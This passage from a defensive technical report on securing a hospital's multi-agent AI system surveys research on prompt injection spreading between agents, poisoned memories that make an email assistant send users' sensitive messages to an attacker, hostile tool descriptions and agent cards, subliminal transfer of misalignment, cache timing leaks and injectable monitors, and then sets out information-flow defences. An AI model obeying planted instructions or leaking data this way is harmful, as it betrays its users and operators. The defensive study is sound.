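where k is the number of other agents that an infected agent contacts in each round and p is the share of them it infects. The number of infections grows at first if r is greater than 1. Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts, so even the most resistant model gave r = 5 × 0.40 = 2. Their projection treats all agents as equally connected, which real networks are not, but it shows why a model that resists most attacks can still sustain an outbreak.

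According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), warnings written into the agents' instructions reduced the success rate from 0.65 to 0.37 at best. With five contacts, r would still be 1.85. A temporary sandbox that kept agents from changing their own permanent settings reduced the success rate to zero in the tests. None of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined enabled the controls that would break the cycle.

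The hospital's building controller accepts only messages made of fixed fields, so an infection cannot reach it through messages (p is zero). An infection could still reach it if the building controller installed extensions from the same library as the purchasing controller.

### Memory that outlasts the session

An agent's memory persists between sessions. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured how long an attacker can exploit this. In the tests, an email assistant read one malicious email and saved its content to memory. The assistant worked normally until the user mentioned a sensitive subject such as tax or health. The stored text then caused it to send the user's message to the attacker.

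The attack was as effective after 100 harmless sessions as immediately after the email. After those sessions, 80% to 100% of attacks succeeded with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% with GPT-5-mini, depending on how the assistant stored its memories. An automatic search had refined the emails against the assistant beforehand, so these rates apply to a persistent attacker.

Ordinary defences against prompt injection examine the output of tools, so they often miss harmful text stored in memory. The system loads that text into the model's standing instructions at the start of a session, instead of passing it in as tool output, and developers train models to trust those instructions more than anything else.

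Das and colleagues tested four defences that act on the memory itself. The table shows the attack success rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 sessions, as a range across the types of memory each defence applied to. The last column gives the average success on seven types of harmless task for an assistant that searches its past conversations.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
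|---|---|---|
| None | 80–100% | 99% |
| Store only what the user writes | 5–10% | 89% |
| Store nothing from a session that has read outside content | 0–5% | 71% |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 20–85% | 89% |
| Block sending in any session affected by outside content | 0% | 71% |

Average scores don't show which tasks each defence breaks. Storing only the user's words left the assistant unable to remember most of its own suggestions, and success on tasks that depended on them fell from 95% to 25%. With all sending blocked, the assistant could not read an email and then answer it without a person's help. Limiting length was the weakest defence because attackers could write shorter instructions.

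The purchasing controller reads outside email in nearly every session, so a rule against storing anything from such sessions would leave it with almost no memory. The hospital could instead let it propose changes to the supplier list, such as a new phone number, for staff to approve. The building controller reads no outside text, so it can keep its own memory.

Das and colleagues tested one assistant with one user, but the attack does not require the same agent to store the text and act on it later. That is the main reason to split a memory store that two domains share.

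To clean up after an attack, staff need to know when each memory was written and what it came from. Some memory systems make this difficult because they merge new information into existing entries, so a false statement can end up in the same entry as true ones. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread.

### Tool descriptions and agents' claims

Two protocols have become common for connecting agents to other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, connects one agent to another. In both protocols, the two sides exchange descriptions before any work begins.

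Under MCP, the agent's software requests a list of tools from each server. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of inputs, and the software usually puts all of this into the model's context. The server's owner can therefore bias the model's choice of tool, as Jing and colleagues warned, and may also affect what inputs the model provides and which other tools it calls.

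Under A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card" that states its name, skills, address and how to log in. Another agent can read the card to decide whether to give that agent work. A haulier's agent could claim on its card to be the approved carrier for all urgent hospital deliveries, and an orchestrator that chose agents by description alone might accept the claim. A digital signature on the card would show who published the claim, but not whether it is true.

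In Paul and Nandy's tests, instructions hidden in tool descriptions or input definitions succeeded in 42% of attempts, the highest rate among three models from 2024. This is weak evidence of how current models would respond. The rate was close to the 44% for instructions hidden in data that outside services returned, which suggests that tool descriptions should be treated with as much suspicion as tool output.

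A shared tool directory can connect two domains even if they never use the same tool. Suppose the hospital keeps one directory for all its controllers, and each controller loads every description in it. A supplier who writes the description of an ordering tool for purchasing then also puts text in the building controller's context. The building controller has no permission to order anything, but the description may still affect how it handles the door.

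The hospital should therefore give each controller only the descriptions of its own tools. Staff can approve the wording once. An ordinary program can then store a fingerprint of the approved text and refuse any tool whose description no longer matches it. This check has to run every time the controller loads its tools, because an MCP server can change its tool list after staff have approved it.

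### One base model for every controller

The hospital's controllers could have separate memories, tools and credentials and still run on the same language model. An attack that works on one will then probably work on the others. This matters most when the hospital uses one model to check another.

Suppose a checking model reviews each delivery notice, and each of the two models misses 5% of attacks (an illustrative figure). If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same attack 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the share becomes

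p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

With ρ = 0.5, both models miss the same 2.6% of attacks, about ten times as many as if their misses were independent. Yang and colleagues similarly note that when agents vote, a common model, prompt or source of evidence can make their agreement look stronger than it is.

Using models from different makers should reduce the correlation, but they can still share weaknesses. In the OpenClaw tests, attacks that spread through shared extensions succeeded against all five models, at rates from 53% to 91%. An ordinary program that compares the notice with the order book is a better second check, because it doesn't interpret language and so can't misread it in the same way.

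Contamination can spread more directly between domains when a shared model is fine-tuned. Ko and colleagues give the hypothetical example of two organisations that share updates to their content-moderation models. An attacker changes some of the first organisation's training labels so that disguised advertisements count as acceptable. When the second organisation installs the update, its model also starts to let such advertisements through, and neither organisation notices.

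The same thing could happen inside the hospital without an attacker. If staff fine-tuned one model on data from all three domains, the purchasing controller might reproduce patient details it had learned in training. Blocking messages from records to purchasing would not help, because the information would already be in the model. The hospital can avoid this by keeping the base model unchanged and training a separate set of additional weights for each domain on only that domain's data.

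### Subliminal learning

Removing sensitive content from the training data may not be enough either. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that one model can pass a trait to another through data that has no visible connection to the trait.

In their main experiment, they instructed a "teacher" version of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A program discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a "student", the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

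They repeated the experiment with a teacher they had fine-tuned to write insecure code. The fine-tuning had also made the teacher give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, before training the student. The student gave harmful answers to almost 10% of a set of open questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers.

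The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. It did occur between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which apparently started from the same initial weights. Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason for this condition. A simplified version uses a teacher and student that start from identical weights. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On some input, the teacher's output then differs from the original by about JΔ_T, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. Training the student to match the teacher's output changes its weights by

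Δ_S ≈ α JᵀJ Δ_T,

where α is the size of the training step. It follows that

Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ α ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student's weights therefore never move against the teacher's change, and usually move partly in the same direction, whatever the input was about. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different J and the result would no longer hold. The proof covers one small training step, and the evidence that the effect persists through a full fine-tuning run comes from the experiments.

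Ordinary messages between controllers don't have this effect, which depends on training. When Cloud and colleagues showed a model the numbers in its context without training on them, it did not acquire the preference. The hospital is at risk if its staff train the building controller on the purchasing controller's output. Even if a filter removed every supplier's name from that output, the building controller could still acquire a tendency that an attacker or a training error had given the purchasing controller. The hospital should train each controller on examples written by people or produced by the unmodified base model. If it has to use another controller's output, it should start from a different base model and test the trained controller for unexpected behaviour.

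### Shared caches

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it can begin an answer. To save time, many providers use prompt caching, which stores the results of this processing and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. The second request gets a faster reply, so anyone who can send requests to the same cache and time the replies may learn that somebody recently sent a prompt with that beginning.

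In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching. They timed replies to repeated prompts and compared those times with the times for new prompts. They repeated the comparison using two accounts in one organisation, then accounts in different organisations. Statistical tests detected caching at eight providers. At seven, including OpenAI, at least one model's cache worked across organisations, so one customer could in principle test guesses about another customer's prompts.

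Gu and colleagues told the providers about the results before publishing them. At least five providers made changes, such as describing their caching rules in their documentation or no longer sharing caches between organisations.

Those changes protect the hospital from other customers, but they don't separate its own controllers, which all belong to one organisation. Suppose each request to the records controller begins with a patient's name and ward. An attacker who has taken over the purchasing controller, and can use it to send and time requests through the hospital's account, could try a name and see whether the reply comes unusually fast. Each try gives at most a yes or no, and the attacker has to guess the exact text up to that point. Recovering a whole record this way would be slow, but the attacker might be able to find out whether a well-known person is in the hospital.

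The hospital can give the records controller an account under a separate organisation at the provider, or turn caching off for it if the provider allows this. If it can do neither, it can put a long random value at the start of every records prompt, so that no one else's request can match. Turning caching off or adding random values makes requests slower and more expensive. Yang and colleagues found little controlled research on timing channels between agents, so nobody can yet say how often attackers could exploit them.

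### Quotas and monitors

A shared account also lets one domain slow another down. If a flood of supplier email makes purchasing use up the hospital's quota with the model provider, the building controller can't respond to a delivery notice and the lorry waits outside. The fire exits still work because they don't depend on a model. The hospital can prevent the delay by reserving part of the quota for each domain.

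A monitoring system is also a shared component. If the hospital used a language model to check all three controllers' logs for unusual behaviour, that model would see both patient information and text written by suppliers. An instruction hidden in a supplier's email could reach it through the purchasing controller's log. Yang and colleagues point out that central oversight can detect more but also concentrates sensitive information and control in one place. The hospital's monitor should therefore only read logs and alert staff, with no tools and no way to write to any controller. It should read the records controller's log in a separate session, and its alerts about purchasing should go to people who already have permission to see purchasing data.

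## Tracking where information came from

When the building controller receives a delivery notice for 6.30, the notice doesn't show whether a member of staff or a stranger chose that time. A *label* would show this. It is a tag that records how secret a piece of information is and how trusted its source is. An ordinary program keeps the label attached as the information moves, and blocks any use that the label rules out. Computer scientists call this information-flow control.

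### Secrecy and trust

Labels follow two rules from the 1970s. Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rule (1973) is that information must not flow to anyone who isn't authorised to receive it. Biba's trust rule (1977) is that information from a poorly trusted source must not influence an action that requires a more trusted one. In the hospital, the secrecy rule mainly restricts patient records, which are secret but reliable. The trust rule mainly restricts suppliers' emails, which are hardly secret but could come from anyone.

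Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, apply both rules in one test. Write C for secrecy and T for trust. Information x may flow to a destination d only if

C(x) ≤ C(d) and T(x) ≥ T(d),

where C(d) is the highest secrecy that d may receive and T(d) is the lowest trust that it accepts. Anything made from two pieces of information, x and y, takes the more restrictive label on both counts:

C = max(C(x), C(y)), T = min(T(x), T(y)).

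The maximum is only defined if one of the two is more secret than the other. Patient records and supplier prices can't be ranked this way, because different people may see each. Denning (1976) solved this by arranging labels in a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two labels have a single least restrictive label that covers both. For example, each label can list the permitted readers. If the ward staff and the chief pharmacist may read one file, and the buyers and the chief pharmacist may read another, only the chief pharmacist may read a report that draws on both.

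### From the supplier's email to the door

Most agent systems use simpler labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the common version, which has two levels of trust and two levels of secrecy. The hospital's delivery notice would get its label as follows.

| Information or tool | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email | Public | Untrusted |
| Approved order, from the order book | Secret | Trusted |
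| Delivery notice, made from both | Secret | Untrusted |
| Door program | Accepts public or secret | Accepts only trusted |

The purchasing controller takes the order number from the order book and the time from the email, so the notice is both secret and untrusted. It passes the test for secrecy but fails the test for trust, so the door stays shut. If the building controller rewrites the notice as a door command, the command inherits the notice's label and fails the trust test too.

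This stops the thief, but it also stops every real lorry, because the time in a genuine notice also comes from an email. So the hospital needs a controlled exception that raises the label after a check.

Labels also have to record what information a decision depended on. Suppose the purchasing controller's plan is to send a standard 6.30 notice if the email asks for an early delivery. Staff wrote the whole notice, but whether it goes out depends on the email. Girrens and Wang therefore give each step inside an "if" the label of the condition. They label both branches because their checker runs before a branch is chosen.

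### Labelling everything a model has read

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), applies these rules to a language model that chooses its next action after reading the result of the last one:

1. The model's context has its own label for secrecy and trust.
2. Whenever the model reads something new, FIDES combines the new label with the context's label.
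3. When the model proposes a tool call, an ordinary program compares the label of the context, and the labels of the values in the call, with the tool's policy.
4. The program allows or blocks the call before the tool runs.

FIDES can also keep a result out of the model's context by storing it in a variable. The model can then pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model extract something from it, as in the dual-model pattern. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES is modestly less useful than unprotected systems on the AgentDojo benchmark. Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

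FIDES labels the whole context because nobody can say exactly which inputs shaped a model's output. In an ordinary program, the label of a total calculated as price times quantity depends only on those two values, but a model's next word may depend on anything it has read. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that for now the only safe assumption is that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. They warn that labels then lose their purpose, because every piece of data ends up with every label.

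This causes *label creep*, in which restrictive labels spread to everything derived from labelled information and block more and more work. If the hospital's purchasing controller reads a supplier's email at eight, its context is untrusted from then on. When a nurse asks it to order gloves at nine, the ordering tool rejects the call, although the email had nothing to do with gloves. Starting a fresh context for each task helps only until the controller retrieves something from memory.

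One proposed remedy is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and pass on only their labels. This would spare the glove order, but the protection would then depend on correctly estimating the influence of an email that an attacker wrote.

### SPA: saved results keep their labels

Girrens and Wang designed SPA for agents that keep information from one request to the next. In their example, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice on Monday and to pay it on Tuesday. An attacker has put a false bank account in the invoice. The agent may follow the user's instructions on both days and still pay the attacker.

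SPA has the model write a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. The model sees a description of each saved result, such as "invoice from Monday's request", but not its contents. The plan can use only six kinds of step: retrieve a saved result, call a tool, have a quarantined model extract data, show something to the user, branch, or repeat. Because there are so few kinds of step, a program can trace the labels through the whole plan and reject it before any step runs. When Tuesday's plan retrieves the invoice, the invoice still has its "untrusted" label, so the payment tool's policy doesn't allow its use.

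Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and on a version that splits each task into two to five successive requests. They used GPT-5.4-nano and ran 949 attacks in each configuration.

| Test | Label checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| Single requests | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Successive requests | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
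| Successive requests | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

Writing the plan first provided nearly all the protection. In the single-request test, the label checks stopped four more attacks and nearly halved the share of completed tasks. The checker rejected about 53% of the plans, usually because they passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data, as many ordinary tasks do.

The test probably understates the value of labels, however. Its attacks relied mostly on planted instructions, which don't affect a fixed plan, with or without labels. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that it only weakly tests attacks that stay in memory and take effect later, such as the false bank account. The 0.2% in the last row is about two attacks, and the benchmark recorded two attacks as successful although SPA had rejected the plan.

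### APPA: what to do after a refusal

In SPA, a rejected plan ends the request. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) aim to let agents continue safely after a refusal. They prove that a blocked agent can't meet a secrecy or trust requirement by reading more, since each new item either leaves the context's label unchanged or makes it more restrictive. APPA therefore searches for other permitted ways to proceed and offers them to the agent. For instance, a manager might approve that one call, or a program the organisation trusts might remove the confidential parts of the data.

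An agent can also avoid the restrictive label by reading in a temporary branch:

1. The agent fixes the form of the answer it needs, using only types such as yes/no, a number within limits, or a choice from a list.
2. APPA copies the conversation into a branch, which starts with the same label as the original.
3. The branch reads the untrusted page, and its own label becomes untrusted.
4. A program checks that the branch's answer has the right form, passes it back and discards the rest.

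The original context never contains the page, so the agent can keep using its tools. But a hijacked branch can still return a false answer that is correctly formatted. Kravchenko and colleagues say that the answer keeps its "untrusted" label unless the organisation explicitly decides to treat it as trusted.

APPA also checks the label that a call would produce. One tool in the tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company in a single call. A program that checked only the agent's current label would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet.

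No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs of agents protected by APPA, which were tested with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On AgentThreatBench, a benchmark of 24 tasks involving poisoned memory, hijacked agents and stolen data, the protected agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the tasks, depending on the model and prompt. On Bench-Corp, the researchers' own set of 20 longer office tasks, they completed 87% to 91%. Agents without enforcement completed 90.0% to 92.5% of the Bench-Corp tasks, but 30.0% to 39.5% of the attacks on them succeeded.

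Refusing calls was enough for security in these tests, and the recovery options let the model complete more tasks. When Kravchenko and colleagues removed the suggested ways forward, GPT-5.6 Luna completed only 35.0% of the Bench-Corp tasks. Without temporary branches, it completed 56.5%. No attack succeeded in either case.

Kravchenko and colleagues also tested two configurations of FIDES, which completed 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp tasks and let through 26% to 35% of the attacks. These results are little evidence of how well FIDES could do, because they wrote its policies themselves and left out several of Bench-Corp's rules, such as exactly who may receive a document. On the memory tasks in AgentThreatBench, one of the FIDES configurations completed more tasks than APPA with every model.

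### SafeFlow: following a request across agents

SPA and APPA each follow labels mainly within one agent. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) follows them across a group of agents that divide up a task. In its example, one agent reads a file of login settings, another extracts an access token and a third emails it to an outsider. Each step can look reasonable when checked alone. Unlike SPA, which treats the user as trusted, SafeFlow also covers harmful requests from the user.

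SafeFlow has seven labels. Two mark protected sources, such as credentials, four mark risky actions, such as sending something outside, and one marks text that tries to override the system's instructions. SafeFlow copies labels along every message and delegation between agents, and holds back irreversible actions until it has reconstructed the whole path. A program then releases an action only if the task requires it and its target is authorised.

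Across four benchmarks, the average attack success rate fell from 69.3% to 12.7% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp running the defence. The best of the three other defences reduced it to 27.5%. The average share of harmless tasks completed fell from 95.0% to 90.6%. When Dai and colleagues let only three of the seven labels pass between agents, the attack success rate rose to 22.8%, so passing labels between agents provided much of the protection.

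The remaining 12.7% reflects SafeFlow's partial reliance on a language model to recognise sensitive requests and reconstruct what happened. SPA doesn't share this weakness because its labels come from fixed policies for each tool and source. SafeFlow's final check follows fixed rules, but it can't act on a label that the model failed to assign. Attacks designed to hide the evidence, for example by disguising the target of an action, succeeded between 20.9% and 24.5% of the time.

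These rates make SafeFlow more suitable as an extra alarm than as the hospital's only barrier. The hospital's mediator can already identify which controller sent each message, so the hospital can label messages by sender and doesn't need a model to infer that a supplier's email is untrusted.

### How the shape of a network spreads labels

If every controller that receives a labelled message keeps the label, the way controllers are connected affects how much work the labels block. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measures this in a simulation without language models.

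Each simulated task consisted of a set of tool calls, usually 20, some of which needed the results of others. The researchers divided the calls at random among the agents and marked some as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call, or received or relayed labelled information, took on the restrictive label and kept it. Nothing in the simulation could lower a label. The loss of utility was

L = (tool calls that introduced the restrictive label or ran under it) / (all tool calls).

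This measures how far labels spread, and a real system might still allow many of those calls. Gregory and colleagues separated the effect of the network from that of the task by subtracting the loss in an ideal network, which has a direct link wherever one agent needs another's result and no other links. They called the difference excess loss.

The main comparison used 1,000 tasks and ten million simulated runs on each of ten networks with five tool-calling agents. In a full mesh, every agent is linked to every other. In a star, all messages pass through an extra agent at the hub. In a hierarchy, they pass through two managers and a supervisor. In a ring, each agent is linked to two neighbours. The table gives the excess loss with four sensitive calls and the number of links the hospital would have to monitor in networks of 5 and 20 tool-calling agents.

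| Network | Excess loss, 5 agents | Links, 5 agents | Links, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | None | 10 | 190 |
| Ring | About 3 percentage points | 5 | 20 |
| Hierarchy | About 4 percentage points | 7 | 22 |
| Star | About 5 percentage points | 5 | 20 |

Denser networks lost less because messages passed through fewer intermediaries, each of which would have picked up the label. Across nine of the networks, the Spearman correlation between density and loss, which compares their rankings, was −0.96. A value of −1 would mean that every denser network lost less. With only nine networks, the result is better evidence for the general pattern than for the exact figure.

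Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each agent's context acts as a separate compartment. But a full mesh needs a link for every pair of agents, so going from 5 agents to 20 multiplies the links by 19, while a star needs only four times as many.

As a compromise, Gregory and colleagues suggest a network that includes each possible link with a probability of 0.3, which would have 70% fewer links than a mesh on average. Their example with five agents saved less, using 7 of the 10 possible links, because they had to discard networks that left some agents unconnected. A network of 20 agents should come close to the 70% reduction, with about 57 links instead of 190.

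Giving all the sensitive calls to a few agents also reduced the loss in every network, which supports the hospital's decision to keep patient records with one controller. But the difference between the ideal network and the sparser ones grew, so this works best when agents that need each other's results are directly linked.

The star's penalty depends on the hub retaining what it relays. Once a sensitive result passes through such a hub, for example an orchestrator with a memory, the hub adds the restrictive label to everything it sends afterwards. The hospital's mediator can instead forward each message with that message's own label, without retaining it. Under the simulation's rules, this kind of hub should spread labels no further than direct links would, although Gregory and colleagues did not test one. If so, a hospital with 20 controllers could have the small number of links of a star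 without its excess loss.

The ideal network performed as well as the full mesh, which suggests that links add no value if no task uses them. The hospital's table of permitted flows is already close to this design, since it has no entries between purchasing and records. But labels still spread in the ideal network, so a good layout only delays the hospital's need for exceptions.

### Who may make exceptions

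*Declassification* lowers a secrecy label, and *endorsement* raises a trust label. Both are controlled exceptions to the rule that labels only become more restrictive. The hospital already uses both. The daily heating notice declassifies one fact from the admissions list, whether a ward will be open. The mediator endorses a delivery time after comparing the notice with the order book.

Each kind of exception should require approval from the person responsible for the harm it could cause. The records manager is responsible for patients' privacy and therefore approves the heating notice. The head of security is responsible for the doors and decides which checks are enough to endorse a delivery time. No controller may approve its own exceptions or edit the table of permitted flows.

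Kravchenko and colleagues tie each approval to one exact call. If a manager allows an agent to email a report to an auditor, the approval covers sending that report to that address once. It doesn't change any labels, so the agent needs a new approval to send the same report to anyone else. The approver can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, but APPA limits in advance what each may permit.

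The mediator's endorsement would cover only the fields of one delivery notice for one open order, but a careless exception covers much more. Suppose the mediator keeps refusing genuine delivery notices, so an administrator marks everything from one supplier's email address as trusted. The setting was meant for delivery times, but it also covers bank details, order quantities and any instruction in the text. A thief who gets into the supplier's mailbox can send all of these with a trusted label, and every tool that relies on the label will accept them.

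Some exceptions require judging what text means, which an ordinary program can't do. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an outsider gives an agent a list of true and false statements about a patient and asks it to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the outsider learns which statements are true from the ones it leaves. A filter that searched outgoing text for secrets would find only those the outsider had written.

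The FlowSeal system stops every message or edit bound for an unknown recipient and sends it to a separate model, along with the protected records the agent may have used. That model outputs only "safe" or "blocked". In simulated tests, 0% to 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked. Agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% with the best of the other defences.

FlowSeal's guarantee holds unless the checking model wrongly outputs "safe". Shim and colleagues also exclude prompt injection from the attacks they consider, so their results don't show how the checker would respond to an instruction planted in the text it reads. The hospital's heating notice avoids this risk because no model writes it.

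In FlowSeal, the patient or other owner of the data can also approve a disclosure. Shim and colleagues intend this approval to cover only the records named in the request, but their rules move the recipient to a list of trusted recipients, to whom the agent may always write. Such a system should treat approving a disclosure and trusting its recipient as separate decisions. Otherwise, a patient who agrees to send one letter to an insurer might also allow the agent to send that insurer the whole file.

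An exception is also unsafe if an outsider can choose what it releases. If the purchasing controller could ask whether a given ward would be open on a given day, a supplier's email could prompt it to ask about the ward where a well-known patient was staying. Each answer would be a permitted declassification. The daily heating notice prevents this because nobody can choose which ward it reports on or when.

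## Proving that one domain cannot affect another

A label check that handles a hundred emails correctly may still fail on the next one. A proof can cover every possible sequence of events, but it requires an exact definition of "cannot affect". Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave the standard definition, *noninterference*, in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can see.

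### Comparing two runs

Let w be a sequence of inputs from all the domains, and let seen(v, w) be what domain v sees after that sequence. Let remove(u, w) be the same sequence without domain u's inputs. Then u does not interfere with v if, for every w,

seen(v, w) = seen(v, remove(u, w)).

It follows that if two runs w and w′ differ only in u's inputs, v cannot tell them apart:

seen(v, w) = seen(v, w′).

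This is because removing u's inputs leaves the same sequence in both cases.

Suppose the hospital's records and purchasing controllers share a printer that numbers its jobs, and the last job was number 56. In the first run, the records controller prints a discharge letter and then the purchasing controller prints an order, which is job 58. In the second run, there is no letter, so the order is job 57. The number the purchasing controller receives depends on what the records controller did, which violates noninterference. Over a day, the gaps in the purchasing controller's job numbers show how many letters the records controller has printed.

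If the printer keeps a separate count for each domain, the order is job 57 in both runs. These two runs then satisfy the definition, but a proof has to cover all the others too. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, presents a standard method called *unwinding*, which replaces the endless list of sequences with three checks on single steps:

- What a domain sees depends only on its own view of the system's state.
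- If two states look the same to a domain, they still look the same to it after any one input.
- An input from a domain that must not interfere leaves the other domain's view unchanged.

If every kind of input passes the checks, noninterference holds for input sequences of any length. With separate counts, purchasing's view is its own count, which printing a letter doesn't change. The shared count fails the third check.

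Goguen and Meseguer excluded some problems from their approach, including whether users are who they claim to be and what someone can infer by combining answers that are each permitted. A proof of noninterference between the payroll and personnel agents would therefore not have stopped the contractor who questioned both.

### Communication through a mediator

The hospital wants purchasing to affect the building controller, but only through the mediator. The standard definition can't express this. If purchasing must not interfere with the building controller, even a properly checked delivery notice is a violation. If purchasing may interfere, it can do so by any route.

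The problem remains even if the policy also lets purchasing affect the mediator and the mediator affect the building controller. The standard definition only makes sense for *transitive* policies, in which permission for A to affect B and for B to affect C implies permission for A to affect C. Rushby proves that these are exactly the policies that a ranking of security clearances can express. The hospital's table is not transitive, because it lets records send the building controller a heating notice and lets the building controller send purchasing a supply request, but doesn't let records affect purchasing.

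*Intransitive noninterference*, which Rushby bases on work by Haigh and Young, changes which inputs the comparison removes. It keeps an input from purchasing if a chain of permitted steps could have carried its effect to the building controller, and removes it otherwise. Consider this sequence:

1. Purchasing sends a notice for Tuesday.
2. The mediator forwards what it has received.
3. Purchasing sends a notice for Wednesday.
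4. The building controller reads its door schedule.

The comparison keeps the Tuesday notice because the mediator acted after it, and removes the Wednesday notice because the mediator has not acted since. The system passes if the building controller's schedule is the same with and without the Wednesday notice. If the schedule already shows Wednesday's delivery, purchasing has a route to the building controller that bypasses the mediator.

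A mediator that forwarded every message unread would also satisfy the definition, which restricts the route a message takes but doesn't require the message to be true or harmless. A proof of this kind would therefore not rule out a thief's false delivery notice. Rushby notes in his example of an encryption device that specifying what the intermediate components must do is a separate problem.

Once the mediator has acted, the definition also allows information about everything purchasing did before then to reach the building controller, including things that were not in the forwarded notice. The hospital therefore needs a separate argument about what the mediator passes on, such as one based on its list of permitted fields.

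These definitions are easy to get wrong. Rushby reports that Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt to handle mediated communication was incorrect, as was Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem. His own earlier method, which was to remove the permitted channels and prove that the remaining parts were isolated, also had a subtle flaw. He had a computer check the proof of his 1992 theorem.

### When the controller gives varying answers

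A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Two runs may therefore differ even if no information has passed between domains. The comparison has to be between probabilities. For every result r that domain v can observe, and any two runs w and w′ that differ only in u's inputs,

P(v sees r after w) = P(v sees r after w′).

Suppose the purchasing controller marks 30% of its orders "urgent" when a ward is closed and 45% when it is open. A supplier could learn little from one order, but by counting the urgent ones among a hundred, it could usually tell whether the ward was open. Each order looks normal, so checking messages one at a time would not find the leak.

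A program can also leak information by stopping early or running forever, and many security definitions tolerate some of this leakage. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, worked out such a definition for agents. They first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but found that this was the wrong definition. Their version requires that the two sets of probabilities could come from one common set, with some runs cut off before they finish. In the illustration below, some runs produce no order.

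| Result | Ward open | Ward closed | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent order | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary order | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| No result | 0.2 | 0.2 | |

The larger values add up to 0.9. This is no more than 1, so the two cases are compatible and the definition allows them. In the earlier example, where every run finished, the larger values were 0.45 and 0.70. These add up to 1.15, so that system does not meet the definition.

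If every run finishes, the definition requires the probabilities to be equal. Otherwise, the difference between the two cases (half the sum of the gaps between their probabilities) can't exceed the average chance of getting no result. Here the difference is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2. The guarantee is therefore weaker for a system that often stops without a result.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof of this type for working software concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel that can serve as the separation kernel Rushby proposed in 1981. *seL4 from general purpose to a proof of information flow enforcement* (2013) presents a computer-checked proof that the kernel's actual code, 8,830 lines of C, satisfies a variant of intransitive noninterference. According to 2013 slides from NICTA, an Australian research institute, the proof applied to single-core computers and did not cover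 timing.

The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some low-level assembly code were correct. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that researchers have since removed the assumption about the compiler on two types of processor, 32-bit ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V, by verifying that the compiled program matches the C code. In 2026, the seL4 Foundation announced that Proofcraft, a verification company, had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

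The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the confidentiality proof holds only for channels in its hardware model, which is known to omit some. The proof covers everything one program could learn from data stored in the kernel, but not what it could learn by timing an operation.

Devices are another gap in the proof. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration accounts for the hardware that limits which memory a device can reach. If the purchasing controller's partition could send arbitrary commands to a network card, it might use the card to read patient records in another partition's memory, and the proof would not rule this out.

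On a suitable computer, seL4 could keep the hospital's three controllers from reading or changing one another's memory, and its proof would be much stronger evidence of that separation than a test. But a typical controller sends its prompts to a model in a provider's data centre, which the hospital's kernel doesn't control. The proof also doesn't cover how a supplier's email affects a model's decisions inside one partition.

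### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues address what happens inside the agent. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for writing agents, simple enough to allow proofs about every program written in it. A program can send a prompt to a language model, run code the model writes in reply, copy a conversation for a side task, or clear the conversation.

LLMbda labels conversations as well as values, much as FIDES labels a model's context. Code that the model writes in reply inherits the conversation's label, and so does everything that code computes. Programmers can build the dual-model pattern by having a model read untrusted text in a separate, cleared conversation, but the language doesn't require it.

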